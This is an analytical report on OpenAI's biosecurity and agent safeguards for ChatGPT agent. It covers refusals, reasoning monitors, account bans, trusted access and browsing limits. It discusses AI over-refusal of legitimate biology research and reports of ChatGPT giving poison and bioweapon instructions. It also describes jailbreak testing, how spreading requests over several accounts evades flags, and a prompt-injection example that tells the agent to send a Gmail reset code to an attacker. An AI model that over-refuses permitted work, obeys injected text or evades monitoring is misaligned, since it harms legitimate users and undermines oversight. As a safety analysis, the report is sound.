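OpenAI also tested whether people without biology training could get useful information from the agent with its safeguards in place. It first tried the method on experienced testers with no background in biosafety. A vendor then recruited contractors trained in other sciences, engineering or mathematics. After at least a day of practice with the agent, each participant took two one-hour quizzes with 10 to 15 written answers. One quiz covered abrin, a plant toxin, and the other covered anthrax. Participants could use the agent for one quiz, and for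 the other they had search engines and other resources but no AI model of this kind.

On the abrin quiz, participants averaged 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On the anthrax quiz, they averaged 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect on participants' ability to answer.

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect of 0.6 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the participants' scores varied. The published margins of error suggest that this was about 14 percentage points on the abrin quiz and 16 on the anthrax quiz. OpenAI then tested whether the agent's effect was greater than 0.6 and found no sign that it was (the p-values were 0.95 and 0.99).

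Values that high count against a large effect, but they do not rule out a smaller one. A rough calculation from the same margins puts the agent's effect on abrin scores between a loss of 3 points and a gain of 15, so the observed gain of 5.8 points could be chance or a real improvement. For anthrax, the range is from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 11. A study with fewer than 50 people in each group cannot narrow these ranges much further.

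In the system card, OpenAI also used the study to assess whether someone could collect dangerous information piece by piece over many sessions. It judged the risk low because novices in the study had gained no significant benefit. This argument is weak because OpenAI estimated that an attacker would need weeks or months, while participants had an hour for each quiz. The study is better evidence that the agent did not quickly make novices well informed.

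The quizzes also tested written knowledge, not laboratory skill. Marshall and colleagues describe a later randomised trial in which novices carried out virology-related laboratory work with or without help from mid-2025 models. The trial found no statistically significant overall benefit, although there were signs that the models helped with individual steps. It had limited power to detect a difference because so many participants in both groups failed to finish the whole procedure.

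### What was new after o3

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the model was below the High threshold, but OpenAI had already trained it to refuse high-risk biological requests while answering harmless ones. OpenAI had also added a reasoning monitor for biological and chemical risk that could block responses. It compared this monitor to one it used for image generation, so the basic technique did not come from the High designation. OpenAI was also developing classifiers to identify risky biological prompts and help it act against accounts.

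OpenAI tested o3's monitor in a simulation on 309 conversations that testers had flagged as unsafe after about 1,000 hours of work. The monitor missed four, a recall of 98.7%. The agent's reasoning monitor scored 83.8%, but the two scores are not directly comparable because OpenAI built the agent's test partly from attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The o3 test did not cover attackers who change their approach after being blocked, for whom OpenAI relied on human monitoring.

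In June, OpenAI wrote that monitors on all products using its frontier models blocked responses that looked unsafe. It had also described a cautious policy on dual-use questions, under which models would offer high-level insight but leave out step-by-step instructions and help with laboratory problems. The agent's two training rules follow that policy closely.

Refusal training, automated blocking and human review therefore all predate the first High launch. For the agent, OpenAI more plausibly extended these safeguards and added to the evidence supporting them. The o3 system card does not mention the three published categories, the two-stage design or monitoring of all traffic, though OpenAI may have had some of this in place by June without describing it. OpenAI also published more testing with the agent's launch, including the novice study and the work by FAR.AI.

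The training also became stricter in practice. On the prompts resembling real traffic, the share of unsafe responses fell from about 10% for o3 to 3% for the agent. The designation is a likely reason, since the two models had similar biological capabilities. But some of the improvement may have come from better safety training overall, because the agent also beat o3 in areas unrelated to biology on OpenAI's more difficult general test of prohibited content. On threatening hate speech, for example, the agent scored 0.891 and o3 scored 0.746.

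GPT-5 had the same two training rules and two-stage monitor as ChatGPT agent, and the monitor scanned the same three kinds of content. OpenAI did not repeat its tests of the monitor's accuracy because it was reusing the models from the agent's monitor. GPT-5's monitor also scanned tool calls, so this scan was not unique to the agent, although it is especially useful for a product that can take actions.

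OpenAI was already using the core biology safeguards, and the designation made them a condition of release. OpenAI appears to have added the stricter training and wider monitoring at least partly because of the designation, but its documents do not show exactly which parts it added between o3 and the agent.

### The cost to legitimate biologists

Researchers could lose useful help even when the safeguards worked as OpenAI intended. A vaccine developer who asked for a detailed protocol would get a general answer because the policy required it. Researchers also lost help when the model mistakenly refused, or the monitor mistakenly blocked, something that the policy allowed.

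OpenAI expected such mistakes. It wrote that it had favoured catching dangerous content over avoiding false alarms, and that the system would sometimes block safe uses. It also thought its policy was more likely to cause too many refusals than too few.

The best direct evidence of over-refusal from the launch is that the 16 PhD testers reported 25 cases in which the agent seemed unnecessarily cautious in a safe conversation about biology. These reports show that over-refusal happened, but not how often. The testers were trying to get dangerous information, so their conversations were not typical of a biologist's work, and OpenAI did not say how many safe conversations they had. OpenAI had published a score of 0.84 for o3 on answering harmless requests about sensitive topics in general, but it published no comparable figure for the agent's handling of biology.

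In August, OpenAI acknowledged that a choice between answering and refusing works poorly for dual-use subjects, because a model can often answer safely at a general level. It trained GPT-5 to produce "safe completions", which give as much help as the policy allows. OpenAI said this made the model both safer and substantially more helpful than o3. The agent could already give general answers on dual-use topics, so safe completions refined its approach. They did not give ordinary users the detailed protocols that the policy withheld.

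Later research shows that companies handle biology requests very differently. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a choice between refusing often, which can frustrate clinicians, students and researchers, and refusing rarely, which can give dangerous knowledge to anyone who asks. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models, including GPT-5.5, and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%.

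The model that was best at telling risky requests from harmless ones ranked only seventh for how often it refused, so a high refusal rate did not mean that a model made this distinction well. Weidener and colleagues also note that a refusal can stop an automated research process completely, since each step depends on the one before it. One wrongly blocked step could likewise end an agent's long task.

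*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and agent software. The models often refused routine research tasks and also missed many concealed threats. According to the paper, this is because refusals tend to depend on the wording of a request instead of the underlying biology. OpenAI's second-stage monitor was meant to do better by reasoning about what an answer would enable, but the company published no test of the agent on ordinary research.

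Users of OpenAI's later products have also complained. In a 2026 thread on the company's forum, *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research*, a user reported frequent blocks since GPT-5.6 while debugging code, searching for papers and summarising results. In another, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a self-described virologist in Taiwan reported the same warning on a personal account. These reports are unverified, come from people with a reason to complain, and concern models released long after the agent, but they fit the pattern OpenAI had predicted. OpenAI now tells users on its help page to contact support if it repeatedly blocks a clearly harmless request. It also advises them to leave out procedural details that their purpose does not require.

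Reports of ChatGPT answering dangerous requests also continued. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarised a Wall Street Journal investigation. Hundreds of users had reportedly asked ChatGPT about making poisons or biological weapons since the previous summer, and some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often because this could obstruct health researchers.

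The Decoder also reported that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in the autumn of 2025. If so, the company did not treat the rating as permanent, although Marshall and colleagues note that it classified the later GPT-5.5 as High in biology and chemistry.

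## Account bans and access for vetted biologists

When the monitor caught a dangerous request, OpenAI could block the answer and ban users who sought help with biological weapons. It could already ban users for biological misuse before the launch. In July 2025, OpenAI also planned to give vetted biologists a version of the agent with fewer restrictions, but the biology model it launched for vetted customers in 2026 was not a version of the agent.

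### From a flag to a ban

A ban is meant to stop a user who could otherwise rephrase a blocked question and try again. OpenAI scanned conversations with the agent for possible policy violations and used its categories of biological content to find accounts that needed review. It combined automated systems with human review, involving experts on biological threats, to decide whom to ban. It also had measures against people who used several accounts or returned after a ban, and in extreme cases it might notify the police.

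In its system card, OpenAI described who risked a ban in two different ways. In the passage on enforcement, it referred to users "attempting to leverage ChatGPT Agent to create a biological threat". Elsewhere, it wrote that it would ban users who requested dangerous biological content.

The difference matters to honest scientists. Under the first description, the graduate student who wanted more virus from her vaccine cultures would keep her account because she has no harmful purpose. Under the second, she might lose it because her question falls in the high-risk category. An expert reviewer is more likely than software to recognise ordinary vaccine work, but still has to infer her purpose mostly from what she typed.

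### Why bans suit a slow attack

OpenAI expected an attacker to question the agent for weeks or months. NTI concluded that a project this long makes it feasible to detect the user and intervene.

Even a weak monitor would catch almost everyone who kept making dangerous requests. If each request had a one in ten chance of leading to a flag, someone who made 50 would have a 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, chance of avoiding every flag.

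The calculation assumes that each request has an independent chance of detection and that all come from one account. Someone who spread the 50 requests over five accounts would have about a 35% chance of keeping any given account free of flags. OpenAI listed the use of multiple accounts, takeovers of other people's accounts and the return of banned users among the weaknesses an attacker might exploit, which explains why it wanted measures against repeat accounts. Each new account on a paid product also costs money.

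A universal jailbreak is a harder problem because a method that hides one request from the monitor may hide them all. OpenAI addressed this when discussing GPT-5, saying that an attacker would set off many flags while developing the method.

Tests of GPT-5 lend this some support. OpenAI reported that its system blocked people trying to jailbreak the model on Gray Swan's platform once every four messages on average. In another test, 19 people with PhDs in biological fields attacked GPT-5 through the API, the interface developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. They reported 46 potential jailbreaks after about 380 hours of work. OpenAI thought that only three contained information specific enough to be of practical use for a weapon, and that its monitor would have blocked all three.

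The testers therefore worked for more than 120 hours per useful result, which would give reviewers plenty of time to notice a real attacker. But someone who got a finished jailbreak from someone else could skip most of that work and would set off far fewer flags.

OpenAI admitted that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after the agent's launch. It considered this risk acceptable partly because it might ban or report users who tried to get dangerous biological content.

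Account review could also guard against people who collect information piece by piece, since a reviewer could notice a pattern across several conversations that each look harmless. OpenAI did not make this argument when it discussed that risk, and relied instead on its short quizzes for novices. It did not say whether reviewers looked at a user's whole history or only at the flagged conversations.

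### The one published test

OpenAI published one test of its enforcement process. It sent two days of traffic from its outside testers through the automated and human review system. Every tester active in those two days entered the queue for high-risk human review, and staff reviewed and banned their accounts.

This shows that the stages of the process worked together. It is weak evidence of how many real attackers OpenAI would catch, because the testers were seeking dangerous material and had no obvious reason to avoid a ban. OpenAI did not state how many accounts it banned, but its main group of biology testers had 16 members. Even if the test had covered 16 accounts and caught them all, the result would be statistically consistent with a system that missed about one such user in six.

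The test also did not measure the rate of false bans, because it included no ordinary biologists. In one sense, every ban in the test was false, since the testers were working for OpenAI and none was planning an attack. Their messages justified the bans, but the bans suggest that a researcher who sent similar messages for a good reason could also lose their account.

OpenAI did not report how long the process took. A ban after several days could still interrupt someone who needed months of help with a virus, but it would come too late to stop someone who needed only one good answer about a poison.

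Reviewers handled flags from a limited group of testers, so the test does not show how they would cope with flags from all the agent's subscribers. OpenAI also did not report any banned tester trying to return under another account, so there is no public evidence that its measures against repeat accounts worked.

### What was new in July 2025

OpenAI could ban people for abuses such as fraud with or without the High designation in biology. In the part of the system card about ordinary product risks, it said that its Usage Policies covered all its services, and it promised automated and human review of abuse by the agent's users.

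OpenAI's enforcement against biological misuse began before the agent launched. In its June post, OpenAI described account suspensions, further investigation of users and possible reports to the police. A blocked answer triggered an automated review, followed by human review if necessary. OpenAI was already using early versions of these protections on o3, a model rated below High.

| | June 2025 post | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 |
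|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Account suspension | Ban | Ban, including for individual users of other companies' products |
| Reviewers | Automated systems and people | Automated systems and people, with experts on biological threats | Same as the agent |
| Repeat accounts | Not mentioned | Measures to prevent return | Same as the agent |
| Police | Possible in egregious cases | Possible in extreme cases | Same as the agent |
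| Published enforcement test | None | Two days of testers' traffic | None |

The July card added expert reviewers, measures against repeat accounts and the enforcement test. OpenAI may have had the first two in June without mentioning them, since it was withholding details that could help people evade its safeguards. The change from "suspension" to "ban" may only be in wording.

OpenAI was already using account enforcement before the High biological designation. The designation made enforcement a condition of release because bans were part of the company's case that its safeguards were sufficient.

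### Users of the API

GPT-5 was the first model that OpenAI both treated as High and offered through the API. Each ChatGPT user has an account with OpenAI, but an API customer is a developer, whose own users may be unknown to OpenAI. If one of those users is dangerous, banning the developer's account could also cut off thousands of innocent people, while leaving it open could let the dangerous user keep access.

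OpenAI introduced a field called "safety_identifier", which lets developers label each of their users. If OpenAI saw repeated requests for harmful biological information, it would recommend that the developer use the field and might withdraw access if the developer refused. Once the developer used the field, OpenAI could delay answers to a flagged user until the monitor had checked them, or reject all of that user's future requests.

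OpenAI might also ask developers for identity or payment information. Some customers have agreements under which OpenAI does not keep the text its models generate for them, but it still screened that text for biological and chemical danger.

OpenAI described these measures in its section on High biological risk and introduced them with its first High model in the API. They are good evidence that the designation could lead to new forms of enforcement. The agent did not need them because it launched inside ChatGPT.

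### What emerged about bans and police reports

OpenAI has published little about how often it bans people for biological misuse. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) described the company's February 2026 report on misuse of ChatGPT. The bans Reuters listed involved accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and influence operations.

Most of what is known about biology bans comes from a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation of the hundreds of people who had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). The company banned the users but did not notify the authorities.

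These figures concern ChatGPT in general, so they cannot show how many people OpenAI banned for using the agent. Pearl places the requests in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder reports that they have arrived since then.

If the reports are accurate, OpenAI's review process found people it wanted to ban, but some had already received detailed instructions. This is consistent with enforcement being a second line of defence. OpenAI based its reasoning about weeks or months of probing on a study of how someone might weaponize a respiratory virus. That reasoning applies less well to poisons, which made up most of the reported cases.

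A ban also does not undo the answers a user has already received. Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of the investigation, describes a user who received detailed instructions for making ricin, a highly toxic poison, and mentioned killing his parents. OpenAI banned him without alerting the authorities. A banned user could also try another chatbot. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* reports that people had sent similar requests to Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. According to Mediafax, it was unclear whether these requests were real attempts to make weapons or tests of how the chatbots would respond.

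OpenAI said in 2026 that it reports conversations to the police when it identifies an imminent and credible risk of harm, a more specific standard than the "extreme cases" it referred to in 2025. If Mediafax's account of the ricin case is complete, it is hard to see why the case did not qualify. OpenAI may have had other information suggesting the threat was not serious, but it has not published its reasons.

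No federal law required OpenAI to report these users. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026 that would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents. This description leaves unclear whether one user's request for a weapon would count as an incident.

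### What OpenAI promised biologists

OpenAI proposed trusted access for legitimate researchers who lost detailed help under its refusal policy. In June 2025, it wrote that it was developing ways to give vetted institutions "maximally helpful models" for work on diagnostics, countermeasures and testing methods.

The July system card described a programme OpenAI was building to give certain customers in biodefence and the life sciences a less restricted version of the agent. OpenAI would consider each applicant's biosafety, security and intended use of the model. Approved users would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but the system would still block help with weaponization, and the Usage Policies would still apply.

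For the graduate student, this could mean specific changes to her virus-growing protocol instead of a general explanation. She still would not get help evading checks on synthetic DNA orders.

OpenAI acknowledged that the programme would make the agent's safety depend partly on the participants' security, because someone who broke into an approved laboratory's account could get help that the public version refused. OpenAI considered this risk minimal because of its strict conditions and vetting.

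The programme was not open when the agent launched. In August, OpenAI was still building it, now called the Life Science Research Special Access Program and with GPT-5 as the model. No customer is publicly known to have received a less restricted version of ChatGPT agent before OpenAI withdrew it.

### What became of trusted access

An undated OpenAI help page, *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, described the programme as still under construction but explained how to apply. Only select institutions with a service agreement could take part, and they had to request an application from their OpenAI account representative. Approved users could get more detailed dual-use answers, but OpenAI would still block weaponization and "other acute risks". OpenAI acknowledged that its standard safeguards could cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

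The first clearly dated opening of access came on 16 April 2026, nine months after the agent's launch. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a model designed for biology, drug discovery and medical research. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that selected business customers could try it through a trusted access programme. They had to be working to improve human health, doing legitimate life sciences research, and maintaining strong security and governance.

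At first, only qualified business customers in the United States could use GPT-Rosalind, according to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*. Early partners included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI then extended access in several steps:

- In May, it launched Rosalind Biodefense. As OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* explains, the company would pay for trusted developers to use the model to build defences against biological threats. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, also reported an offer to the US government.
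- In June, OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced a separate route for trusted government partners. The company kept the power to narrow or revoke access, and excluded dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful.
- On 11 September, OpenAI ended the preview and made GPT-Rosalind available worldwide to eligible organisations.

The terms of OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* also require approved customers to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over prohibited use of the approved credentials. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to this are exempt. A large drug company can probably accept such a term more easily than a small laboratory.

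This way of selecting customers favours established institutions. Even if her project were harmless, the graduate student could not join the special access programme by herself, because her university would need an agreement with OpenAI. In the forum thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user complained that broad biology restrictions would add another barrier for scientists in Brazil and other countries where computing, laboratory supplies and institutional support are already unequal. This is one person's opinion, but under OpenAI's published conditions, a scientist without a well-resourced institution might struggle to get access.

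### Whether the designation led to trusted access

OpenAI announced trusted access in June 2025, a month before it released the agent, as part of its preparations for models that would reach High. The idea therefore cannot have come from the agent's designation alone.

The Framework does not require a company to offer vetted biologists a less restricted model. OpenAI could have met its High standard by applying its dual-use restrictions to everyone. But the designation made an exception for vetted users more useful, because OpenAI could no longer freely relax those restrictions for all users.

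OpenAI also planned the trusted access programme for GPT-5, its next High release, and had described no such programme for o3. Trusted access is therefore best classed as a result of the designation, in the sense that OpenAI designed it for models at that level. In July 2025 OpenAI had only promised the programme, so it did not change what any user of the agent could do at launch.

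## Limits on browsing, tools and actions

ChatGPT agent asked permission before it bought anything, paused if the user stopped supervising it in an email account, and refused to make bank transfers. OpenAI also restricted the agent's terminal, switched off its memory and blocked some websites. In the system card, OpenAI attributed these limits to the risks of an agent that acts online, which were prompt injection, mistakes, and users who ask for something forbidden. It did not attribute any of the limits to the High biological designation. Operator, which was below High, already had most of these limits.

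### What each limit did

| Limit | What it did at launch | Risk OpenAI gave as the reason | Did Operator have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmations | The agent asked before a step with real-world effects, such as placing an order or sending an email | Prompt injection, mistakes | Yes |
| Watch mode | In a sensitive setting, such as a logged-in email or bank account, the agent paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation | Prompt injection, mistakes, disallowed tasks | Yes |
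| Terminal restrictions | The terminal could fetch only images, certain datasets and related information from the internet | Prompt injection | It had no terminal |
| Memory off | The agent could not use what ChatGPT remembered about the user | Prompt injection | OpenAI did not mention memory |
| Blocked websites | The agent could not open certain sites associated with harmful or illegal activity | Disallowed tasks | Yes |
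| Refused transactions | The agent would not transfer money between accounts, gamble or trade in regulated goods | Disallowed tasks | Yes, though OpenAI did not mention gambling |

OpenAI's help page gives an example of the attack that most of these limits address. A user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner by checking their calendar and recent emails. While researching restaurants, the agent finds a malicious comment with instructions to find a password reset code in Gmail and send it to an attacker's website.

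Several protections could stop this. OpenAI had trained the model to ignore such instructions and ran monitors to detect them. If the agent opened Gmail in its visual browser, watch mode would require the user to stay and supervise, and the agent should ask before sending anything.

The terminal gives an attacker another way to get data out, because a short command can send a file to any server. OpenAI therefore limited the terminal to GET requests, the kind a browser uses to fetch a page or a picture. It also restricted what the terminal could fetch, because an attacker can hide stolen text in the address of a GET request. OpenAI switched off memory too, so a successful attack could not expose what ChatGPT had learned about the user in earlier chats.

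Confirmations also protect users from the model's own mistakes. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test of 100 typical tasks, such as shopping and managing email, on a version of Operator without safeguards. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes, but the other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

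OpenAI was less consistent about why the agent refused bank transfers. The system card describes them as a disallowed task, but the launch post lists the refusal among protections against mistakes. Neither reason concerns biology. The post's separate section on biological risk lists threat modelling, refusal training, monitors and enforcement, but none of the limits in the table.

### What Operator already had

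When OpenAI released Operator in January 2025, it rated it Low for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, on the Low-to-Critical scale in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI replaced Operator's original model, based on GPT-4o, with one based on o3. In an addendum to the o3 system card, OpenAI (2025) rated the new version below High in biology and chemistry. A High designation therefore could not have been the reason for either version's limits.

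Both asked for confirmation before they finalised purchases or sent emails. In *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) published part of an unofficial copy of Operator's instructions, which another researcher had obtained. According to this copy, the model had to ask before the last step of any task with outside effects, including deletions, appointments and moving files. It was not supposed to ask before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a shopping cart.

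Watch mode also came from Operator. OpenAI introduced it for sites where a mistake could do more damage, such as email services, and wrote in July that the agent's version worked "as with Operator". Once the agent entered a sensitive setting, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task. OpenAI did not say whether it had also done so in Operator.

Operator refused to make banking transactions or trade stocks. It was also supposed to refuse to buy regulated goods. In OpenAI's example, a user wanted a regulated drug precursor delivered to a home address for "personal research purposes", and Operator declined. The restriction therefore already covered some dangerous chemicals six months before OpenAI treated any model as High in biology and chemistry.

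OpenAI described the websites it blocked for Operator and for the agent in almost the same words, as sites linked to activities that its Usage Policies prohibit. The agent's blocklist also covered connectors. On the help page, OpenAI gave a broader purpose for the list, "security, safety, and compliance", and said that business customers could ask for more sites to be blocked.

Operator also had a monitor that checked the screen for prompt injection and paused the task if it found any. It caught 99% of 77 attempted attacks and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT agent had several such monitors but published no accuracy figures to compare with Operator's.

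Only the terminal restrictions and the disabled memory were clearly new in July 2025. The o3 version of Operator had no terminal. OpenAI probably disabled memory because the agent was a mode inside ChatGPT, which could already remember things about its users, while Operator had its own website. OpenAI noted that the agent could use more tools at once than earlier products, which could make a prompt injection more damaging. In the launch post, it also cited the agent's wider audience as a reason for adding safeguards.

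OpenAI said these two limits and watch mode applied "at launch" and that it might revisit them. It also expected to keep adjusting how much supervision the agent required, to make the product more useful while keeping it safe. It did not describe the biology refusals or monitor as temporary, though it said it would revisit the assumptions behind its biological threat model.

### Whether the agent was stricter than Operator

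If the designation had led OpenAI to restrict the agent more generally, the agent should have been more cautious than Operator on ordinary web tasks. In July, OpenAI published five results that allow a comparison with both versions of Operator. In every row, a higher score means safer behavior.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for confirmation when it should | 91.0% | 90.8% | 92.1% |
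| Ignored irrelevant instructions in the visual browser | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Resisted attempts to steal data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Resisted attempts to make it fetch data and send it out | 67% | 58% | 75% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks | 89% | 92% | 98% |

ChatGPT agent did better than the o3 version of Operator on only one of the five tests, the one on irrelevant instructions. A third of the attacks that required the agent to fetch private data succeeded, compared with a quarter for the o3 version. The agent also failed to refuse 11% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, compared with 2% for the o3 version.

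OpenAI did not publish the number of cases behind most of these scores, so a gap as small as 91.0% versus 90.8% means little. The three prompt-injection scores also leave out the monitors, confirmations and other protections around the model, so a user of the finished product would have been safer than those scores suggest.

OpenAI said the confirmation score was an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. The agent did much better on the most serious actions. It asked for confirmation every time before completing a financial transaction or changing permissions on a document, and 99.9% of the time before sending a high-stakes message. It also passed all eight manual tests of whether it would accidentally share sensitive data.

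Reliable confirmations partly make up for the weaker refusals. If the agent wrongly agreed to transfer money, it would probably still have asked the user to confirm before completing it. That protects the user from the agent's mistake or an attacker's hidden instruction, but it doesn't stop a user who wants to make a forbidden transfer.

In May, OpenAI had reported confirmation rates of 94% for the o3 version of Operator and 92% for the original, each a point or two above the July figures. OpenAI did not explain the difference, which may come from a revised test. Comparing the agent's 91.0% with the May figures would make the agent look worse than it did in the direct comparison.

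In biology, by contrast, the agent gave unsafe responses less often than o4-mini, which was below High, on both of OpenAI's sets of prompts. OpenAI therefore became stricter about biology, while the agent handled money and private data about as well as Operator or worse. This is what one would expect if the designation changed the biology safeguards but not the ordinary agent limits. The comparison with Operator is imperfect evidence because OpenAI had given its o3 version extra safety training for computer use, which may have made it unusually cautious.

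OpenAI had also been reducing unnecessary refusals since Operator's launch. It had tuned the first version to be "especially cautious", and on one standard test that version answered only 55% of harmless requests, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. In a later test of agent-specific tasks, the rate of unnecessary refusals fell from 30% for the original Operator to 13% for the o3 version. ChatGPT agent's lower score on financial refusals may be a side effect of this effort, but OpenAI published no comparable figure for how often the agent refused harmless tasks.

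### Limits on other browser agents

In October 2025, OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. OpenAI presented its agent mode as a faster version of ChatGPT agent that worked inside the user's own browser. Its limits differed from ChatGPT agent's. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or reach other apps and files on the computer. It also paused on certain sensitive sites, such as bank sites, to make sure the user was watching.

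According to OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT Atlas*, the agent also could not read or write ChatGPT's memories, use saved passwords or fill in forms with stored data.

In some ways Atlas was stricter than ChatGPT agent, which could download files and run code. The difference makes sense because ChatGPT agent worked on OpenAI's remote computer, where faulty or malicious code could not reach the user's own files, while the Atlas agent worked on the user's machine, in a browser that might already be logged in to their accounts. OpenAI said it added the Atlas safeguards because of the agent's access to logged-in sites and browsing history, and did not mention biology.

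Users could also run the Atlas agent in logged-out mode, where it did not use their existing cookies and could enter their accounts only with specific approval. Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) reported that users could decide site by site whether the agent logged in. OpenAI warned users that attackers might still break through its safeguards, access user data and act on logged-in sites.

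Atlas is useful as evidence that OpenAI changed an agent's limits when the product's design changed, but not for judging what an agent would look like without the High designation, because it is unclear which rating applied to its agent mode. That mode was a version of a product OpenAI had treated as High, but The Decoder later reported that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating that autumn.

Anthropic has given similar reasons for caution with its own browser agent, Claude in Chrome. *Using Claude in Chrome safely* directs users to Anthropic's permissions guide and tells them to stop a task if Claude visits unexpected websites or asks for sensitive information, which could be a sign of prompt injection. It also warns that Claude takes screenshots of the active tab, so it can see any private information on the screen. This suggests that concern about prompt injection was common among companies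 making browser agents. However, Anthropic has biological safeguards on some models, so Operator is the better comparison for isolating the effect of a High designation.

### What OpenAI later relaxed

OpenAI's release notes for ChatGPT agent contain only two entries, one for the launch and one for its extension to Enterprise and Edu customers in August 2025. Neither mentions a relaxed limit. The evidence that OpenAI relaxed any limits comes from the products that followed ChatGPT agent.

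Atlas was also short-lived. Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026) reported in July 2026 that OpenAI would retire it on 9 August and move its agent features into ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding tool. OpenAI gave ChatGPT Work a "cloud browser" that runs on a remote computer, like ChatGPT agent's browser.

The cloud browser started with tighter limits than ChatGPT agent. In the July 2026 version of the help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, OpenAI told users to keep tasks to public websites that required no login or payment. A later version allowed logins and included the example of comparing energy plans inside a customer's utility account.

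That later version also lets a task continue after the user leaves the conversation or closes the computer, pausing only when it needs information, a login or a confirmation. Watch mode, by contrast, stopped the agent in sensitive settings when the user left. OpenAI's page describes no equivalent of watch mode for the cloud browser.

OpenAI instead controls the cloud browser mainly through permissions. By default, the user must approve each new website before the browser opens it. Users can also let ChatGPT approve sites that look safe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* notes that these settings cover only access to websites and that consequential actions need separate confirmation. Before the user logs in, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing.

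The memory limit has also weakened. The Atlas agent could not use ChatGPT's general memories, but OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* explains that, if the user turned on "browser memories", it could use details saved from sites the user had visited. A later feature, Computer History, helps ChatGPT recall earlier work from apps and websites the user chooses to include. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* states that the feature is off by default and requires ChatGPT's memory to be on.

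OpenAI appears to have loosened the terminal restrictions as well. *ChatGPT Work*, Chico State's guide for university staff and students, describes the product as running code "in an environment with internet access". That is much broader than OpenAI's description of the agent's terminal, though some filtering may remain. OpenAI recommends that developers who build their own agents use network rules that allow access only to the sites a task requires. The danger that led OpenAI to restrict the terminal remains, but OpenAI leaves these developers to set the rules themselves.

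The ban on downloads in Atlas did not carry over to the browser in ChatGPT's desktop app. There, ChatGPT can download files and work across several tabs, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

All these tools still ask for confirmation. The cloud browser asks before it makes a payment or confirms a booking. In the desktop app, ChatGPT asks before it makes purchases, deletes things or shares personal information. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* still lists prompt injection and data theft as risks. It is less clear whether ChatGPT still refuses bank transfers, because OpenAI says only that the cloud browser may restrict some actions or be unable to complete some transactions.

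OpenAI made at least some of these changes while still applying the High designation to new models, including GPT-5.5, which it classified as High in biology and chemistry. If the designation had required constant supervision or a nearly closed terminal, the company would presumably have kept those limits or replaced them with other biology safeguards. The replacements it described for watch mode were site permissions and phishing checks, which are not specific to biology.

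This argument is weaker than the comparison with Operator. OpenAI has not identified the model behind every tool, and the Framework allows it to change its safeguards as long as they remain sufficient, so a better biology monitor might have allowed it to relax a limit that had once helped with biosecurity. But a simpler explanation is OpenAI's repeated practice of launching agents with tight limits and loosening them later, which began with Operator's refusals, when no designation applied.

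### The biology monitor and possible hidden purposes

One limit on the agent's use of tools did have a stated biological purpose. OpenAI's safeguards for High biological and chemical risk included a biology monitor that scanned the instructions the agent sent to its browser and other tools. The scan could therefore restrict what the agent did online, but only when a task involved biology.

The scan was probably new to OpenAI's browser agents. OpenAI's May 2025 list of safeguards for the o3 version of Operator included a prompt-injection monitor and checks for fraud, but no biology monitor. But in June, OpenAI wrote that it had monitors on all products using its frontier models, so Operator may have gained a biology monitor shortly before the agent's launch. GPT-5, the next High release, also had the scan. The High designation is the best available explanation for scanning all of the agent's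 traffic, even if OpenAI had started scanning browser agents earlier.

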